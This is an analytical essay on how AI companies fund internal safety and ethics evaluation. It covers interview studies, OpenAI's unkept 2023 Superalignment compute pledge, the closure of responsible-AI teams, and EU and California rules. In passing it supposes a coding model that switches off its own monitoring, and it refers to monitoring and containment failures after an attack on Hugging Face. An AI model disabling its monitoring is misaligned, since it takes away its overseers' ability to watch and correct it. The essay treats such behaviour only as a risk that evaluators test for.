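The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all 161 resulting studies, dated from 2019 to August 2025, without using generative AI. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

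That is about three-quarters of the studies, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect this work. A paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of 1,000 people, and researchers who ask about obstacles tend to hear about them. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. All nine reviewers had previously published studies of this kind, and five of them worked at Microsoft Research.

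There is broad evidence that this work gets a low priority, but much less that product teams' budgets are the reason. Deng and colleagues cite only four studies for their finding that model developers or product teams set practitioners' timelines and budgets. Two of the four link short deadlines to shallower tests for bias.

### Finding a willing product team

Ahlawat and colleagues provide the closest look at how evaluators get their work. One of the researchers conducted all 26 interviews by video between February and July 2023, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Half the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve other businesses. Most were engineers, product managers or project managers. The researchers left out legal and policy staff, and people who only did research, because they wanted to know how the work affected products.

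Some of these people had to find a product team that would let them test something. The teams that agreed often had members with a personal interest in ethics or fairness, and enough time to answer questions and arrange access. Engineers and research scientists sought product teams' cooperation on top of their formal duties. Some ethics teams ran workshops on fairness measures or past scandals, which sometimes led to projects.

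This arrangement probably sends evaluators to the products that need them less. Managers who care about fairness may already have asked their engineers to check for it, while those who have never thought about it, or who suspect a fault they would rather not confirm, have less reason to volunteer. If evaluators find few serious faults in the products they are invited to examine, the company can't conclude that its other products are equally safe. Ahlawat and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but a company could by comparing the faults in volunteered products with those in a random sample of its products.

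Even willing product teams offered evaluators very different terms. An applied scientist described several recent projects in which evaluators had worked inside product teams, joining at different stages of development and with different staffing and access to information. Even without internal billing, then, how thoroughly the company examined a product depended partly on what the product team was prepared to arrange.

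### Visible products, easy fixes and emergencies

When evaluators could choose their work, they often chose projects that would help their team get resources. They favoured products with many users because they could cite the number of people affected when they asked for support. They also worked on small faults in less prominent products, where they could get quick results and try new methods safely. Responding to emergencies let them show managers why the company needed the team.

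Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leads to a similar prediction if a team's future budget depends on results managers can see. The interviews support applying the model to evaluation teams, although they can't show how much work went undone as a result.

Some of these choices also made sense as ways to reduce harm. A fault in a popular product affects more people, and some teams concentrated on models that influenced many later decisions, so one fix would improve several products. But a rare and severe hazard in a small product would rank low on every criterion, because it affects few people at first, may be hard to fix, and nobody treats it as an emergency until something goes wrong.

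Companies gave ethics staff more control over products during elections, public unrest or bad publicity. One engineer developed a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during such periods, which led to a broader project on the subject. An emergency can therefore lead managers to fund work they would not have funded in advance. However, tools that evaluators build in a hurry for one product are often difficult to use elsewhere.

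Companies reacted to publicity in the same way several years earlier. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Media attention was the most common reason companies acted. Some staff used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

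Eleven of the 26 were volunteering their time on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were heading for launch. These volunteers examined risks no one had asked them to examine, and doing so sometimes harmed their careers. Their work shows that employees may notice a hazard without a budget for looking, but a company can't rely on volunteers having time to catch the next one.

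Companies probably depend less on volunteers now. In Deng and colleagues' review, studies published since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff and regular testing procedures. But the work is still a low priority, and recent interviewees still report that ordinary AI development is much better staffed.

### How voluntary reviews became compulsory

Some of the ethics reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues studied relied on the same goodwill until senior leaders made them compulsory. The voluntary period still had some value because evaluators could improve their methods while product teams got used to the questions.

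Once a review was compulsory, nobody had to request it. Product teams went through it alongside their privacy, security and accessibility reviews. Because they knew it was coming, they had to think about possible harms beforehand. They also had to document their tests, and some senior leaders read these documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked flattering data. Evaluators could insist on essential changes before release and schedule others for later versions.

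Legal and policy staff influenced which products received this scrutiny by flagging the ones they considered high-risk. This gave product managers less control over the choice, but hazards with no obvious legal consequences might get less attention as a result.

Deng and colleagues discuss studies of finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy or discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

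### Tests that nobody has to order

Working closely with one product can produce a test that many others use. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described developing a measure for one product, checking that it was useful there, packaging it for other teams and building it into the company's shared systems. Some companies added fairness measures to their platforms for A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature by showing them to different users. Engineers could then see how a change affected both fairness and the business without asking an evaluator.

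Evaluators also designed better measures when they understood what engineers could use. One company could divide its users into hundreds of subgroups, too many to compare at a glance, so its team considered using the variance between subgroups as a summary. Suppose one model has an error rate of 4 per cent in each of four groups, while another has rates of 1, 1, 1 and 13 per cent. Both average 4 per cent, but the variance is 0 for the first and 27 for the second, so an engineer can see immediately that the second model needs a closer look.

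This is good evidence for keeping evaluators close to products, which is part of the case for request funding and for a mixed budget. But request funding may not pay for the most useful step, making a test work for other teams, because the product team that orders the test has little reason to spend extra on that. One interviewee's team planned to work with 20 high-priority products while building infrastructure that would extend the work to the whole company. Product teams could reasonably pay for the work on their own products, but the shared infrastructure is a better use of a central budget.

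Standard tests can find only problems that someone already knows how to measure. Ahlawat and colleagues advise companies to keep doing one-off investigations too, especially of new technologies. Teams struggled to find time for both, and some put off building reusable tools because they had urgent problems.

### What stays unexamined

Product teams responded best when evaluators could connect a problem to regulation or product quality. Executives could hardly object when a lawyer said the law required something. A test that might reduce a chatbot's false statements could win support because customers would notice the improvement. Some studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

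Hazards outside these categories rarely got attention unless a crisis involved them. One product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fairness would hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team resisted because the project was too small to affect its main goals.

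Regulation could also take resources away from work on other hazards. One team moved from making AI systems easier to understand to legal compliance. A member complained that the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but not for the people who would use its products. The team's funding may not have changed, but its choice of work had narrowed.

People who worked on generative AI at different companies said that some faults that later dominated the news were known before release. In some cases, product teams and ethics staff had disagreed about priorities, and in others, the companies had chosen to release a product and see how people used it. More money for finding these faults would not have helped, because they had already been found.

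Evaluators also avoided proposing work they expected product teams to reject, which makes neglected hazards harder to count. Even a complete record of declined tests would omit those that evaluators never proposed. To learn about these, a company would need to ask evaluators, preferably in confidence, what they would investigate if no product team could refuse.

### What product managers think their job is

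Other staff often assume that product managers make the important ethical decisions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by asking the managers. It cites a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, in which professional ethicists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. The ethicists presented their work as a way to improve the product and tried to get involved early in its development.

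The 25 product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described a more limited role. They tended to see themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and thought other people were responsible for deciding ethical questions. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed another team had already dealt with the risks. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved the tool he was using.

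This is a problem for request funding, which depends on product managers deciding which tests are worth buying. If a manager expects the central team to look for hazards while that team waits for an order, neither will start. Some managers may also be unable to write a useful order. One interviewee said many people didn't know what to test or why.

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles about their use of generative AI. They asked which of eight responsible AI practices people had adopted, including these five:

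| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Asking about the limitations of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Red-teaming or other adversarial testing | 14.2% |

People were more likely to report things they could do alone than tests that needed specialists. When asked about obstacles, 77 per cent said it was unclear what responsible use looked like, while 46 per cent mentioned a lack of resources or tools and 37 per cent a lack of incentives.

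After accounting for company size and industry, the researchers found that the odds of reporting each practice were 1.9 to 4.4 times higher at companies whose leaders were committed to responsible AI. In the same analysis, clear incentives were associated with 1.9 to 4.1 times higher odds of reporting six of the eight practices, including audits, bias testing and red-teaming. Incentives had no statistically clear link to protecting privacy or making models more transparent.

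Company policies on generative AI showed the largest result and were associated with 14 times higher odds of red-teaming. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice 14 times more likely, but odds and probabilities are different. If 10 per cent of people without a policy did red-teaming, 14 times higher odds would put the figure for people with a policy at about 62 per cent, roughly six times as many. The estimate is also probably imprecise, because only about 43 people in the survey reported red-teaming.

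The results don't show that policies or incentives caused the testing. A company with a written policy may also have more money, more lawyers or more demanding customers. The survey measured incentives for employees, not who paid for evaluations, and relied on people's own accounts of what they did. Only a fifth of respondents worked in IT, and people could qualify just by using AI tools at work. Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the interview invitation. The study is helpful for understanding how product managers see their responsibilities, but it is weak evidence about companies that build the most advanced models.

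### Money, timing or authority?

Staff who complain about a lack of support may need engineers, an earlier start or someone who can overrule a product manager. A central budget would help with only some of the obstacles they reported:

| What staff reported | Main obstacle | Would a central budget help? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations over launches were harder when the ethics team had no engineers to offer | Money | Yes, because the team could bring its own | Ahlawat and colleagues |
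| Companies laid off ethics staff | Money | Only if top management kept paying | Ahlawat and colleagues |
| Attempts to involve outside experts in evaluations failed because of cost and mismatched schedules | Money and timing | It could pay the experts but not delay the launch | Deng and colleagues |
| Release dates were sometimes secret | Timing | No | Ahlawat and colleagues |
| A product team refused to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product | Authority | No | Ahlawat and colleagues |

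In the dispute over sensitive uses, evaluators had assessed possible misuse and wanted to block certain inputs and outputs. The product team kept the feature because it thought the feature would help sell the product, but it accepted more cautious advice about other parts of the system. The evaluators had already made their case, and a larger budget would not have let them overrule the product team.

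Product teams usually planned two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics teams wanted to prepare for problems much earlier. One interviewee found that product teams mostly thought about responsible AI at the very end of development, so this person concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending that the team collect new data. Timing is hard to separate from authority here, because an executive with the power to move the launch could have given evaluators more choices.

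Funding can still give evaluators some influence. A product manager is more likely to accept a fix if the evaluators bring the engineers to build it, because it takes less of the product team's time. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend dedicated engineers for ethics teams partly for this reason. People at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference wanted something stronger, a power that nobody could overrule to stop an AI system. The participants were self-selected and interested in responsible AI, so their proposal shows what people in the field wanted but not whether it would work.

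Neither interview study compares centrally funded teams with teams that depend on requests, and Deng and colleagues don't group their 161 studies by funding model. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how a product team can narrow an evaluator's work than of which funding model would prevent it.

### How far the findings apply to catastrophic risk

Fairness evaluators can often tell a product manager that fixing a fault will please customers. That argument is much less useful for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most customers would never notice the fault and most of the harm would fall on outsiders. If product teams are reluctant to pay for tests that could improve their products, they will probably be even more reluctant to pay for these.

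However, some catastrophic risks now have the legal backing that Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees found so effective. The EU's Code of Practice names four hazards, and developers' own release rules make some tests compulsory. OpenAI's safety staff also gained power after the attack on Hugging Face, much as ethics staff did in earlier emergencies. Interviews from 2019 and 2023 may therefore understate the attention named hazards now receive.

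The findings are more worrying for strange behaviour that nobody has classified yet. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding model would switch off its monitoring might persuade a lawyer that this counts as loss of human control, one of the Code's four hazards. If the lawyer disagreed, the evaluator would have no legal requirement or customer complaint to support her. Customers might even prefer a model that finds its way around obstacles. To run the test, she would need staff time and computing power that she could use without persuading a product team.

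Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 concerned older kinds of AI, and called for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They recommended following teams over long periods but acknowledged that access is difficult to get. A researcher who followed a central team through several launches could record which tests its members considered, which they proposed and which they ran. Comparing those records with the team's funding would give much better evidence than asking members afterwards what had held them back.

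## Do promised budgets survive commercial pressure?

A central budget protects evaluators from product managers, but top management can still cut, delay or withhold it. The best-documented example at an AI developer is OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. Microsoft, Meta and Twitter closed central teams that worked on responsible AI. These cases provide direct evidence about technology companies, although much of it comes from former employees and press reports.

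### What OpenAI promised in 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort".

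OpenAI added that it would provide this computing power "over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The company called the new team its main bet on basic research, but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

The opening lines assign the 20 per cent to the new team's effort, while the later passage assigns it to a research problem that several teams might work on. Neither seems to cover ordinary safety work on ChatGPT, which OpenAI described separately.

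The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" excluded computing power OpenAI obtained after July 2023. This limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases.

OpenAI didn't publish a schedule either. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited a person familiar with the team who said that it never learned how the company would calculate its share. The share could have been 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

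Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023, and its total capacity then doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of all capacity as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

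The most generous reading provides 15 times as much computing power as the least generous ones. Even 20 units a year would be only 2.5 per cent of the company's computing power by the fourth year, when it would have 800 units.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions.

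OpenAI's leaders had made the promise and also controlled the quarterly budget, so they could turn down each request without withdrawing the promise or needing a product team to veto anything. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

The team also depended heavily on Sutskever. People close to it said he was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for computing power. He sat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated as chief executive. Five people close to the team said the shortage of computing power got worse after the dispute, though another said it had been a problem from the start.

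Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. The company kept most of the staff but lost both of the team's leaders and the group that had a claim on the computing power.

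Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which didn't comment for his article. But former employees have made similar complaints under their own names. Saunders (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that both of the team's leaders and many of its main researchers left after a struggle for resources.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. Kahn's article gives the same numbers, but only as one possible schedule for the first three years, so it doesn't independently confirm the New Yorker's figure. OpenAI hasn't published usage records that would show the actual share.

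Even if the figure is right, it doesn't strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company could provide 2 per cent in the first year and the rest by July 2027. This defence is weak if the promise was to the Superalignment team, which no longer exists, but possible if it was to a research problem. A pledge this loose lets a company give a team very little for a year without clearly breaking its word.

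### How OpenAI interpreted the pledge a year later

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI added that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this on social media, writing of "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV).

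OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, but it gave them a specific problem to work on. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category, which could include filters for ChatGPT, tests before a launch and monitoring customers for abuse. If OpenAI counts all of these, it might reach 20 per cent without giving any more computing power to research on controlling future systems.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its priorities. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. A four-year budget for one research programme can waste chips if the programme turns out badly. If that was the reason, though, OpenAI could have announced a new budget and explained why. Instead, it said it was keeping the promise, so outsiders had no revised figure to judge.

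### Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and most of the others moved to different teams. Microsoft then laid off the remaining members during 10,000 job cuts across the company.

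Microsoft's explanation was that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy. The October reorganisation is better evidence of commercial pressure because, according to Platformer, a vice president told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

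Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said that Meta would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the move would help it develop these products. Meta mostly reassigned people, but Business Insider had reported that layoffs earlier in 2023 left the team much weaker. It also reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other parts of Meta before acting on its ideas.

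Twitter lost the most people. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off about half its workforce. CNBC later reported that only one member of its machine-learning ethics team had kept a job. Musk said Twitter had no choice because it was losing more than $4 million a day.

All three teams mostly examined harms such as bias, so they were closer to the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed than to a team that tests for catastrophic risks. The companies also closed them for different reasons. Twitter was short of money and had a new owner, whereas Microsoft and Meta were profitable and were rushing to build generative AI into their products.

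Moving evaluators is less harmful than dismissing them, but it can still end work that nobody requested. Suppose a central team has 12 evaluators, four of whom look for new hazards. If the company switches from central funding to embedded staff by moving three evaluators to each of four product groups, it can truthfully report that it still employs all 12. But product managers now set the evaluators' priorities, and the four who looked for new hazards may spend all their time on launches.

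### Budgets that held or grew

Microsoft is one counterexample. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company said the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400. This growth is consistent with what Microsoft said when it closed the Ethics and Society team. But the figure covers people across the company, many of them part time, so it doesn't show how many could drop their work to investigate a new hazard.

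AI developers also made large sacrifices for safety in 2026. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. It had already moved product engineers to security work that spring.

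These decisions are evidence against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure. But they were temporary, and the executives who made them could reverse them. OpenAI's pause came after a series of incidents, so it is better evidence that a company will pay for safety after an emergency than that it will protect a safety budget before one.

The monitoring that OpenAI required after the attack on Hugging Face may last longer than Superalignment's promised computing budget. Teams couldn't resume their work without the monitoring, so a research manager who wants to cut the computing power it uses has to persuade someone to change the rule. Superalignment's managers, by contrast, had to persuade someone each time they wanted more chips.

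OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. This argument is convenient for a company that has just lost time, but it also plausibly explains why promised budgets are fragile. If one developer devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety and its rival devotes a fiftieth, the first may conclude that it has to cut back.

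It isn't possible to estimate how often these budgets survive, because reporters write about teams that close but rarely about teams whose chip allocation stays the same. Developers don't publish the figures that would correct for this.

### What makes a promise checkable

A budget promise needs to specify the total from which the company calculates the share, the period it covers, who receives it, who may change it and who reports on it. OpenAI's pledge was vague about almost all of these.

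| What to specify | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A version that others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Computing power "secured to date", with no amount | All chip-hours available in the quarter, adjusted for the speed of the chips |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | A minimum for every quarter |
| Recipient | A team, a research problem or all safety work, depending on the statement | A named team, or a list of the projects that count |
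| Who may change it | Not stated | The board, by a recorded vote |
| Who reports on it | Not stated | The head of the team reports usage to the board, and the company publishes the total |

Under the checkable version, a company with 10 million chip-hours available in a quarter would have to give the team 20 per cent, or 2 million. If the team received only 300,000, anyone with the report could see the 1.7 million shortfall. The company should report both how much it offered and how much the team used, because a team with too few engineers might leave chips idle. It should also adjust for the age of the chips, because it could otherwise reach 20 per cent by giving the evaluators old hardware that other teams don't want.

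Outsiders need a way to check the figures a company publishes. In late 2026 OpenAI released data on how well successive models predicted text, partly to help the industry agree on a measure of progress. According to InfoCom, the figures came from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders couldn't verify them. They would be equally unable to verify a company's own estimate of how much computing it uses for safety unless an auditor could inspect the usage logs.

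OpenAI's other promises vary in how easy they are to check. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it was "investing significantly more" in resources that would let it intervene sooner when models misbehaved. This statement would be hard to disprove because it doesn't specify a baseline amount, a time period or who would receive the funding.

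The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, was a little clearer. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to causes such as health research, but didn't say when it would spend the money. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported the following March that the foundation had pledged $1 billion over the next year, which people can check in 2027. At $1 billion a year, the larger commitment would take 25 years.

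OpenAI was much more specific about a smaller sum. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* named the recipient, The Alignment Project, and the organisation that would administer the grant. OpenAI also said it wouldn't influence which projects received the money. A promise this specific is easier to make to outsiders, who can say publicly whether the money arrived. Neither this grant nor the foundation's money pays for the company's own central team.

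Companies can also make specific promises about access. In September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would send a team of six for four months, and OpenAI would provide the tools and computing power for the team's tests.

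The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement didn't meet Altman's pledge, because their access would depend on each assessment. He could argue this because "employee-level access" was a clear enough standard to compare with the agreements. Under the agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

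### What the European rules require

The EU's Code of Practice has the most direct rule about resources. Measure 8.2 of its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to allocate appropriate resources to everyone responsible for managing the most serious risks, under the oversight of the company's management bodies. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these include "human resources, financial resources, access to information and knowledge, and computational resources".

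The list closely matches the resources evaluators need, and it applies to those who support and challenge the risk owners as well as to the owners. A company that hired 20 evaluators and gave them no chips would struggle to argue that it had followed the measure.

But the measure requires only "appropriate" resources and sets no minimum. A company could cut its central team from 20 people to 12 and argue, perhaps correctly, that automation had made 12 appropriate. An official who disagreed would have to show which risks the remaining staff could no longer manage, which would require detailed information from the company. The measure also leaves oversight to management, whose priorities are the main threat to a central budget.

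The Commission's report gives priorities for carrying out each measure, but it provides a detailed checklist only for assigning responsibilities. Companies therefore have more guidance on who should answer for a risk than on how large that person's budget should be. METR (2025) included a heading for resource allocation in its outline of a safety framework based on the Code. A company that used this outline would have to address resources, but it might say only that management oversees them.

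Following the Code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to do and pay for this work, but it hasn't accepted Measure 8.2.

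Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

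Those subjects don't include the budgets of internal teams. But the Commission can demand documents that a developer needs to show compliance with the Act. If a signatory relies on the Code to show this, officials could therefore probably ask how it decided that its resources were appropriate. They would have a stronger case for a fine if a shortage of resources had led the company to skip a required evaluation than if it had only cut the team.

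### California and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report certain incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum for staff or computing power. However, if a company put a computing budget in its framework, it would be legally required to keep to that budget or publish the change and its justification.

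Punishing false promises can make companies more honest, but it also gives them a reason to leave specific budgets out of their promises. A developer that promises 20 per cent of its chips to its safety team and delivers 15 has broken a clear commitment, while one that promises "appropriate resources" has probably broken nothing. Requiring every developer to disclose the same figures would avoid this problem, because no company could escape scrutiny by staying vague.

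California can also use older laws, as it did in November 2026, when its attorney general sued OpenAI under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint's introduction focuses on failures of monitoring and containment, not on how much OpenAI spent. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attorney general wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, which could force the company to spend more on monitoring even if the order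 didn't mention a budget.

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI said it had committed to accepting independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. These terms could reveal that a team is underfunded, but they don't require the company to fund it.

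### Funding, testing, disclosure and audits

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a coding model would switch off its monitoring, but the company has just halved her team's computing power. A duty to test would help her if the law or the Code covered that behaviour, because the company would then have to provide the computing power. It would not help her test a behaviour that nobody had classified. To run its compulsory tests, the company might even take computing power from the work she had chosen herself.

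Mandatory disclosure would help if the company had to report a cut to the evaluation team's budget, because employees, customers and regulators could then object. If the company had to publish only its test results, they might see a reassuring score and never learn that the team had stopped looking for other problems. An auditor could discover the cut, but only if the audit covered the team's resources as well as the accuracy of the published results.

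A duty to fund would give her computing power before she had evidence of a problem, but the right amount is hard to choose. A legal minimum of 5 per cent might be wasteful for a company that releases one modest model a year and far too little for one whose agents run unsupervised. A company could also meet the minimum by relabelling ordinary product work as safety, much as one firm's employees relabelled their desktop computers to avoid a charge.

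A more modest rule would let each company set its own figure but require it to specify what the figure is measured against, what period it covers, who receives the resources, how the figure can be changed and how spending is reported. An auditor could then compare the promise with the usage logs every quarter. Management could still cut the evaluator's computing power, but it would have to formally take responsibility for the decision.
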